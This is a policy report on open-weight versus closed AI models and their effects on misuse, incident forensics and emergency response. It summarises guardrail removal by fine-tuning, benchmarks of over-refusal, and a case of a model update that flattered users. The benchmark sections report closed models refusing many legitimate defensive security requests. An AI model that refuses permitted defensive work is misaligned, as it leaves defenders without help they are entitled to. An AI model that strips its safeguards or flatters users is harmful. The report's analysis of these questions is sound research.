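# Open and closed access to frontier AI models: effects on misuse, incident investigation and emergency response

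## Open and closed access, and what each allows after a model is released

AI developers distribute their most capable models in two broad ways. Some publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run, study and change it. Others keep the weights on their own machines and let users send requests over the internet. This choice affects who can misuse a model, who can investigate an attack afterwards, and who can stop one in progress.

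A security team that has just found intruders in its network may have thousands of lines of logs to read, full of attack commands, malicious code and stolen passwords. A language model could analyze them in hours rather than days, but only if it will process such material and the team is willing to send it the passwords. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced this problem in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), guardrails on commercial models blocked its analysis of more than 17,000 logged events, and it ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Intruders can download the same kind of model, so this one case doesn't settle whether open access helps defenders more than attackers.

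### Models, harnesses and guardrails

The policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the parameters that set a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. They are stored in a file, often a very large one, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service. Programmers usually reach that service through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log requests, filter them and cut users off.

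A model alone only turns input into output. To open files, run searches or work through a log over several hours, it needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, permissions and memory and lets it act as an agent. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) points out that much safety work has looked at the model, while the harness largely determines how an agent behaves. (The foundation belongs to an industry alliance that promotes open models, but this point doesn't depend on that.) Open tooling means harnesses, scanners, logging tools and other supporting software with published code. A company can run a closed model inside an open harness, or open weights inside a closed one, so "open" may describe only part of a system.

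Guardrails are a model's trained refusals and the filters that a provider places around it. Once the weights are released, anyone running a private copy can leave out the filters because they are separate programs, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them. A copy altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests is called an uncensored model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models have been altered to disable their safeguards.

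### Why open weights are not open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software normally comes with the code needed to rebuild it and a licence that puts few conditions on the user. Developers of downloadable models usually withhold the training code and the data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them. There is no agreed definition of an open AI system. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe two well-known attempts at one, by the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation, and read both as treating openness as a matter of degree.

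*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what a developer can release into the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (training data, documentation, test results) and material that helps them replicate it (training code, settings, technical papers). An investigator who has only the weights can run a suspect input through the model again and examine its internal activity. Finding out whether a fault came from the training data requires the data itself, which investigators usually don't have. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (Patience, Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) makes a related complaint that security vendors promise "inspectability" without defining it.

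### Access as a range

Solaiman's paper is also where the idea of a release gradient comes from. She looked at five years of publicised systems, from 2018 to 2022, and placed them at six levels:

1. fully closed, with no use outside the developer;
2. gradual or staged release;
3. hosted access through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney;
4. cloud or API access, as with OpenAI's GPT-3;
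5. downloadable weights;
6. fully open, with data and code as well.

Staged release differs from the other items in this list because it describes a schedule. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. Solaiman treats gating as a further choice, since a developer can offer hosted, API or downloadable access to the public or only to selected people. Gating works poorly for downloads because a recipient can pass the file on. Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

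The *International AI Safety Report* uses a finer version of the gradient, which separates an API that only answers requests from one that also allows fine-tuning (further training on the user's own examples). Tse and colleagues note that users have overridden guardrails on hosted models through fine-tuning services, so two closed models may differ considerably in how much control the provider has kept.

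Four levels of access matter most for misuse and incidents: internal use by the developer, trusted access, a public hosted service and downloadable weights. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users a closed model with fewer refusals or stronger capabilities. A model can move through several of these levels. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened an API, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot recall them once others have downloaded them.

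Access also depends on more than permission to use a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the decision to make something available from the resources, usability and usefulness that determine who benefits. A hospital with no suitable servers and nobody who can set up a model gains little from being able to download it. Patience and colleagues doubt that most corporate security teams have the computing capacity and skill that Hugging Face had.

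### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the theoretical case for keeping a powerful model behind a service. Its argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy the model file and pass it on, but they can also use the model as a tool by running it on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

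Shevlane argues that withholding pieces of information works badly as a safety measure because no amount of know-how allows the good uses and rules out the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. A hosted service allows finer distinctions. The developer can set rules on who uses the model and for what (Shevlane calls these use controls), watch for violations, block offenders, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, since a user who can retrain or rebuild the model can remove the other controls.

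One objection to closed access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models, which also have a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead of the companies. He also argues that publishing weights spreads less power than it seems to, because each user gains the freedom to use the model as they like but no say over how anyone else uses it. I think this second reply is sound for society-wide rule-making but not very relevant to the team with the logs, which needs that freedom within hours and doesn't need a say in access policy.

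### Who holds which power after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The table compares them with the powers that people gain by downloading the model.

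| Power | Internal use only | Trusted access | Public hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights | Developer | Developer, and outsiders it admits | Developer, and outsiders it admits | Anyone |
| Run the model privately | Developer | Developer | Developer | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
| See how people use it | Developer | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs each copy |
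| Filter requests | Developer | Provider, often more loosely for vetted users | Provider | Whoever runs each copy, if they choose to |
| Repair it | Developer | Provider, for all users at once | Provider, for all users at once | Anyone, but only for their own copy |
| Cut users off | Developer | Provider | Provider | Nobody, though a host can ban its own customers |
| Recall it | Developer | Provider | Provider | Nobody |

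*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable weights, drawn from earlier work: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. All five follow from users having their own copy of the weights, so a developer can't publish weights to provide the first three and still be able to withdraw access or to monitor or moderate use.

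Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference in the bottom row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Sites that host weights can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier for casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere.

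The developer of an open-weight model, or another firm, can also offer it as a hosted service. The host then has a provider's powers over its own customers, but a customer it bans can download the weights and keep using the model.

None of this guarantees that a provider will use its powers well. Tse and colleagues concede that providers have only a narrow view of what people do with a model's output, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. The entries in the closed columns also hold only if the weights stay secret. The safety report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

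Closed access could improve most in allowing outside inspection. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send an analysis program to the developer, which would run it on the weights and return the results. Researchers could then study a closed model without having its weights, but only if the developer cooperated.

### The stages of incident response

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security or safety incident. The usual reference is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a 2012 edition. It treats preparation as part of everyday security management and divides the handling of each incident into three steps (detect, respond, recover). Lessons from incidents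 are then used to improve the preparation and all three steps.

The 2012 edition divided the work into phases that are easier to match with the table, and the university course page *Incident Response* notes that practitioners still refer to them widely. In preparation, an organisation decides who is in charge, writes plans and sets up tools. In detection and analysis, it notices that something is wrong and works out how far the problem reaches. This phase includes forensic analysis, which uses logs and leftover files to reconstruct what an intruder did and what the intrusion affected. The team then isolates the damaged systems, removes the intruder and restores service. The last phase is a review.

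An incident involving AI may include two models, the attacker's and the defender's, and the type of access that suits one may be wrong for the other. If the attacker uses a hosted model, its provider may notice the requests before the victim notices anything, can suspend the account, and has records for investigators. If the attacker runs open weights on private machines, any record of the requests is on those machines, and the victim has to contain the attack within its own systems.

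When preparing for incidents, defenders can test an open-weight model on old logs and keep that exact copy for use in an incident. A hosted model or its filters may have changed by then. During analysis, a private copy keeps passwords and customer data inside the organisation. With a hosted service, the team doesn't have to supply hardware or set up the model, which may matter more to a small organisation, provided the filters don't block its work.

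### Three outcomes, judged separately

Preventing misuse, investigating incidents and handling emergencies call for different evidence. Assessing misuse requires estimates of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A model that only repeats what cheap tools already offer adds little risk, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large total. Estimates of marginal risk also depend on capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. If other developers will soon publish an equivalent model, keeping one model closed mostly delays open access to its capabilities, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

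An investigation succeeds if someone can establish what happened, soon enough and in enough detail to act on, and if others can check the account. Emergency response depends on someone having both the information and the power to stop the harm in time. A provider that keeps full logs and can shut off its own model is well placed to stop harm from it, but can't monitor or shut off copies it doesn't host.

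A single control can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. A filter that blocks attack code hinders some attackers, but it also blocks responders who paste in the same code to find out what it did. Private use of a model protects a victim's data but also hides an attacker's work. Patience and colleagues trace the industry dispute to two risk models, one based on the defender's ability to inspect a model and the other on the developer's ability to revoke it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, which is a problem if the model is dangerous but also means that a security team can't have its copy withdrawn halfway through an investigation.

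## The argument over whether open access helps attackers or defenders more

Intruders and security teams can both use a downloaded model privately, and nobody can take it away from either. The theoretical dispute is about which group gains more. This dispute predates the models, as people who found software flaws had long argued over whether publishing them helped attackers or defenders more.

### When published knowledge favours defence

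*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. A publication can help one reader carry out an attack and another prevent it, and the balance differs from field to field. Shevlane later argued for structured access.

Publication gives attackers little if they already have the knowledge or would soon work it out, as a well-funded intelligence agency might. It also gives little to novices who lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can apply a finding but could not have reached it themselves.

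For defenders to benefit, someone has to be able to fix the problem, and the fix has to reach the people at risk. Software often meets both conditions, because its maker can fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to every user over the internet. A flaw in a common type of door lock is harder to fix because building owners have to replace the hardware. Research on making a pathogen more dangerous doesn't supply a vaccine, and research on nuclear weapons offers hardly any protection against them. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work.

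This theory fits open weights imperfectly. Both sides can learn what to fix or attack from a paper about a flaw. A capable model can search for flaws that nobody has described, so defenders have to run it on their own systems before they know what needs fixing. It can also do some of the skilled work, so less competent attackers benefit too.

### Marginal risk

Shevlane and Dafoe's point about what attackers could find unaided is the basis of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a procedure for assessing one type of misuse at a time:

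1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had increased the risk to society. The gaps also helped explain why the debate had gone badly, since authors had examined different steps and made different assumptions about the rest.

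Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low in the first, where an attacker uses a model to find flaws in software. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But both sides already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open models. Closed access didn't offer a clear advantage either, since a provider can't easily tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's.

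The second case was sexualised images of real people, made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person. Once someone shared an adapted model, people without much skill could use it, in some cases on an ordinary phone. The paper found considerable marginal risk, evidence of actual harm and no good technical defence, although platforms could remove the images and the adapted models.

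The low rating for cybersecurity depends on three stated assumptions: defenders will keep better access to the best tools, they will invest in using them, and better models won't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. All three look less safe than they did in 2024. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Those models were closed, so the incident isn't evidence about misuse of open ones, but it does show how far models' hacking ability had advanced.

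Findings about biology have also become outdated. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. OpenAI later wrote of its Deep Research system that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Marginal-risk assessments therefore need to be dated and repeated as models improve.

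The approach nonetheless won wide acceptance. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. But according to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing alternatives. They add that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning may weaken the safeguards and better reasoning makes a model more useful to anyone who succeeds in misusing it. They propose setting triggers in advance for repeating the evaluation, and reserving the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models, where no existing model provides a baseline.

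Kapoor and colleagues also say that their procedure doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits, count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet. A developer could therefore follow all six steps and still not know whether to publish a model.

### Openness across the whole field

Marginal risk concerns a single release. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) asks what happens when openness becomes normal across AI development. His definition of openness covers source code, research, data, safety techniques and plans, and he doesn't treat downloadable weights as a separate subject.

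Bostrom expects the near-term benefits of openness to outweigh the harms, because free code and ideas spread useful technology at little cost. He worries about the later period when developers come close to building AI more capable than people. If they all have the same algorithms, the race will be closer, and a leader who stops to work on safety may lose the lead. He gives the example of a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead has time for this, but in a tight race some less careful competitor will probably go ahead without it. The same pressure discourages any safety method that makes a system slower or less capable.

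He also considers a world in which attack becomes much cheaper than defence. Suppose engineering a destructive microorganism becomes inexpensive while protecting against it stays prohibitively expensive. Somebody will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose, and the chance of avoiding this falls as more independent groups acquire the technology. Giving it to more well-meaning people doesn't help if they can't use it to build a defence.

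Bostrom doubts the reply that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from shared code may have the same flaw, and openness encourages developers to share code. He takes more seriously the argument that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Outside researchers may also catch safety problems that insiders have convinced themselves don't exist. He considers openness about safety techniques plainly good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else.

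Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, responded to the paper before its journal publication. She asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people concerned with AI safety disagreed among themselves, many of them fearing that power would be concentrated in a few developers. Comparing the benefits to attackers and defenders leaves out this fear. Someone could accept that open models help attackers somewhat more and still prefer them to avoid concentrating power.

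Other writers object that restriction won't work for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people may misuse AI but compares restricting it to nuclear non-proliferation, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Non-proliferation was still only somewhat enforceable, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, and the paper argues that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more mildly that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. It concludes that societies should also work to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

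### How far the comparison with open-source software goes

Advocates of open weights often point to open-source software. Anyone can read the code, so outsiders find flaws that the original programmers missed, and the maintainers publish a fix for everyone. Old copies with the flaw stay on the internet, but this does little harm because the flaw endangers the people who run them, which gives them a good reason to update.

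Models have faults of this kind too. A model may write insecure code or follow instructions hidden in a document. Users want these faults corrected and will usually move to a better version. Having many outside testers is an advantage here, and the comparison holds.

It fails for the fault that worries critics of open weights, a model's willingness to help an attacker. An attacker who runs the model doesn't consider this a fault and won't install an update that removes it. When an outside researcher reports a way around the guardrails, the provider of a hosted model can try to block it, but a weakness in published weights remains in every copy of that version, however many people report it.

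Defenders can also patch the software under attack. When a model finds a flaw in a web server, the server's maintainers can fix it whether the model was open or closed. The security case for open weights depends mostly on this kind of repair. This argument is stronger than the claim that public scrutiny makes the model itself safer, but it applies only in fields where the target can be repaired.

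### The open letter of July 2026

The comparison with open-source software is central to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft and dated 24 July 2026. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington had responded by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter, which doesn't mention China or Moonshot, asks policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

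Most of the letter makes an economic case for open models, saying they make access cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Its shorter security argument is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. It argues that open models make these capabilities widely available and let many teams find and repair flaws. It adds that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

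The premise about comparable capabilities is plausible. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) illustrates why by modeling software flaws as a queue, which they leave when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. In its illustrative example without AI, attackers exploit 2.06 flaws per unit of time. If AI makes both sides four times faster, that rate rises fourfold to 8.24. If only the attackers have AI, it reaches 13.23, and the exposed attack surface nearly doubles. Defenders are therefore better off using AI when attackers have it, but matching the attackers doesn't bring successful attacks back down to their earlier rate. These numbers come from chosen settings and don't describe any real network.

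Defenders could also get comparable capabilities without open weights, through a trusted-access programme that gives them an equally capable closed model and withholds it from everyone else. Whether that would be enough depends on practical matters such as who gets admitted, how quickly, and whether the filters let them work. Hugging Face had access to capable closed models in July but couldn't use them on its attack logs. The letter's case would be stronger if it rested on failures like this one. It currently rests on the assumption that defenders gain more than attackers from a model both can download, which is the point in dispute.

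### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He rejected a ban, which critics had accused the company of wanting, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control.

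He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went well, he argued, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Giving laboratories the same model as the attacker would speed up some of the research, but someone would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

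The example shows that the letter's claim can't be true of every field, but the claim could still be true of cybersecurity, the field the letter discusses. To that extent, the two sides are talking about different fields, and both could be right about their own example.

Amodei opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do whether or not it publishes the weights. He also fears misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may carry more risk here because the developer loses control of them, but a ban wouldn't help because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

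Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. He leaves open whether tests would find open models riskier, and mentions research that might make them safer.

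### Who signed, and what each side sells

The letter had 25 signatories at its launch on 24 July, among them Hugging Face, Meta, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic didn't sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the total as 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August.

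Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open models. Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, sells access to closed models, so cheap open competitors threaten its margins. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

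The specific requests also match these interests. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique, while Amodei wants a crackdown on its large-scale use, which copies the kind of model his company sells. The chip controls he wants would limit Nvidia's market. But interests don't predict every position. OpenAI signed the letter, although it too sells mostly closed models and was preparing a share listing. Knowing these interests also doesn't show whether the claim about defenders is true.

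### What a delay is worth

If open models will catch up eventually, closed access gives defenders time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues that the first model to reach a given level of ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but reaching the same level soon becomes much cheaper, and a couple of years later it may be possible on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Preventing everyone from getting that ability indefinitely would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. A delay is more realistic, and governments and companies can use it to strengthen their defences.

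A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the defender. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a type of flaw in widely used software, and open models gain the same ability four months later (measured lags vary). The closed model's developer gives software makers immediate access to it, and they issue a fix on the first day.

| | Online service | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the fix after | 2 weeks | 6 months |
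| Open models catch up after | 4 months | 4 months |
| Result | About 3½ months' head start | 2 months exposed |

With a lag of eight months, the hospital would finish two months early. With a lag of one month, it would be exposed for five months, while the service would still finish about two weeks early, so the same release decision can be harmless for the service and dangerous for the hospital.

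The example favors closed access because it assumes that nobody misuses the hosted model or steals its weights during the four months, and that software makers get access on the first day. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the hospital could be at risk well before open models catch up.

An open model wouldn't necessarily help the hospital, because the hospital's difficulty is installing the fix. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model that tracks the life of each flaw and the growing number of attackers who exploit it, identifies finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. Defensive AI has to speed up both. An open model that only finds flaws faster would leave the hospital's staff with a longer list of unpatched flaws.

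Toner accepts that a buffer may sometimes be too short. New techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and operators of critical infrastructure may be very slow to change. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new capabilities and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

### Who gets delayed

Closed access gives defenders a head start only if it holds attackers back. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) questions whether it does. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may have none of these options, so restricting access could delay the defender longer than the attacker.

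Commey's model gives each group a rate λ at which it finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model. The average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These are settings of the model and not measurements. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

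and this is also the share of the model's full usefulness that immediate release would add for that group at that point. After one year it comes to about 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more for defenders.

Opportunistic attackers change the result because they have little skill or money and almost no chance of finding a substitute for the model. Nearly 100% of the capability they get from its release is therefore capability they would otherwise lack. Whether release does more good than harm then depends on how many of these attackers there are, how much damage they can do with the model, and how much protection defenders produce with it. Commey also counts the irreversibility of release as a harm. Default safeguards on an open model may still deter opportunistic attackers, though not sophisticated ones.

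A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This creates an exclusive head start only if the defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the window, Commey's assumptions imply that the chance of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

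where λ_S is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With a four-month window and the baseline rate, a service that takes two weeks on average succeeds about 96% of the time. A hospital that takes six months on average succeeds about 42% of the time. (It sometimes succeeds because the formula lets the time vary around the average, whereas the table fixed it at six months.)

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a window for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some settings, and how often depends strongly on the range of values allowed in the analysis. The comparison is therefore useful mainly for identifying what to measure. Someone who claims that withholding a model protects the public should be able to say which attackers this delays, and for how long compared with defenders.

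### The facts that decide a particular field

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, applied to the cases above, give quite different pictures.

| Field | What attackers have without the model | Available defence | Time for the defence to reach people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | Automated tools for finding flaws | Usually a patch | Two weeks in the example |
| Hospital systems | The same tools | Usually a patch | Six months in the example |
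| Sexualised images of real people | Photo editing and older face-swapping tools | Removal by platforms, but no good technical fix | Often after the harm |
| Pandemic pathogens | Published biology, with less help in applying it | Vaccines and treatments, once someone has developed them | Years |

The case for open access is strongest in the first row, where defenders can find flaws in their own systems, fix them and install the fixes before most attackers exploit them. It is weakest in the last row, where attackers can act long before a defence is ready and a single success could kill a great many people. For hospitals, open access could help either attackers or defenders more, depending on the lag and on whether AI can shorten the time they take to install updates. For sexualised images, the argument over any new release comes late because capable models are already on people's own devices.

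Defenders also have to be willing and able to use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it uncertain whether AI currently benefits attackers or defenders more, and points to a handicap that only defenders face. Organisations in critical sectors find AI tools difficult to adopt where reliability is essential because there are no standard methods for checking the tools' quality, whereas attackers can use a tool that fails half the time.

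The tests that Amodei proposes could show whether a model can find serious software flaws or assist with a dangerous pathogen, and comparing the results with those of existing models would give an estimate of marginal risk. The tests wouldn't show how long hospitals take to install a patch or how soon a criminal group could get an equivalent model elsewhere. That evidence has to come from records of patching and actual attacks.

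## Tests of open and closed models on defensive security work

The dispute over who gains more from open weights is partly about how often models refuse defenders' legitimate requests and how well they do the work they accept, both of which researchers can measure. In tests from 2026, open-weight models refused far less often than closed models. The best of them also matched strong closed models at writing rules that detect attacks, but the evidence on other investigative work is thinner.

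### Refusals in a defence competition

Safety benchmarks usually measure how often a model agrees to harmful requests and score every refusal as a success. CyberSecEval 2 (2024) also measured false refusals, but with synthetic exercises. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models all date from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

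The rates varied more between tasks than between models:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis is surprising, given that Hugging Face's requests to analyse its logs were blocked in July. It probably comes from how Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts. They used keywords, put each prompt in the first category it matched, and checked log analysis last. A student's request for help finding malware in a log would therefore count as malware analysis, leaving mostly routine requests in the log category.

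Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they contained different prompts, which may have asked for different things. Keywords explain only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on keywords and statements of authorisation scored 0.57, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused prompts that resembled harmful requests in general.

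Students who told the model their work was authorised, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for those who didn't. The refusal rate reached 50% when a prompt contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers make them too. Removing the claims from refused prompts lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try without rewording.

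The true refusal rates are probably lower than these. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, and in 200 responses that they also checked by hand, phrase matching flagged 50% as refusals while human reviewers flagged only 35%. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, because not every request was plainly defensive. One example in the paper is a request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, which a cautious provider could reasonably decline. The paper also describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but doesn't report the result, so it doesn't show that refusals made any team defend worse.

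### Refusals by current models

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested seven closed and three open-weight models from 2026. For each of 430 tasks built around known software flaws, they asked the models in separate requests to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving it, placing 157 in the lower-risk half of the scale and 273 in the higher-risk half.

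Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. The three open-weight models together refused 15 of 3,870 requests. Ten of those refusals came from the hosting company's filter on one model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, so a team running its own copy wouldn't have encountered them.

The five strict models also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that Saebo and colleagues classed as safe. The lower figure is a poor measure of how often a model refuses ordinary defensive work, because refusing all 157 lower-risk proofs of concept accounts for 27 percentage points, and some providers may consider that a sensible precaution. Of the 430 requests that asked only for analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 5, about 1%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 49%. A team that wants a model to review its code therefore learns little from knowing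 that the model is closed.

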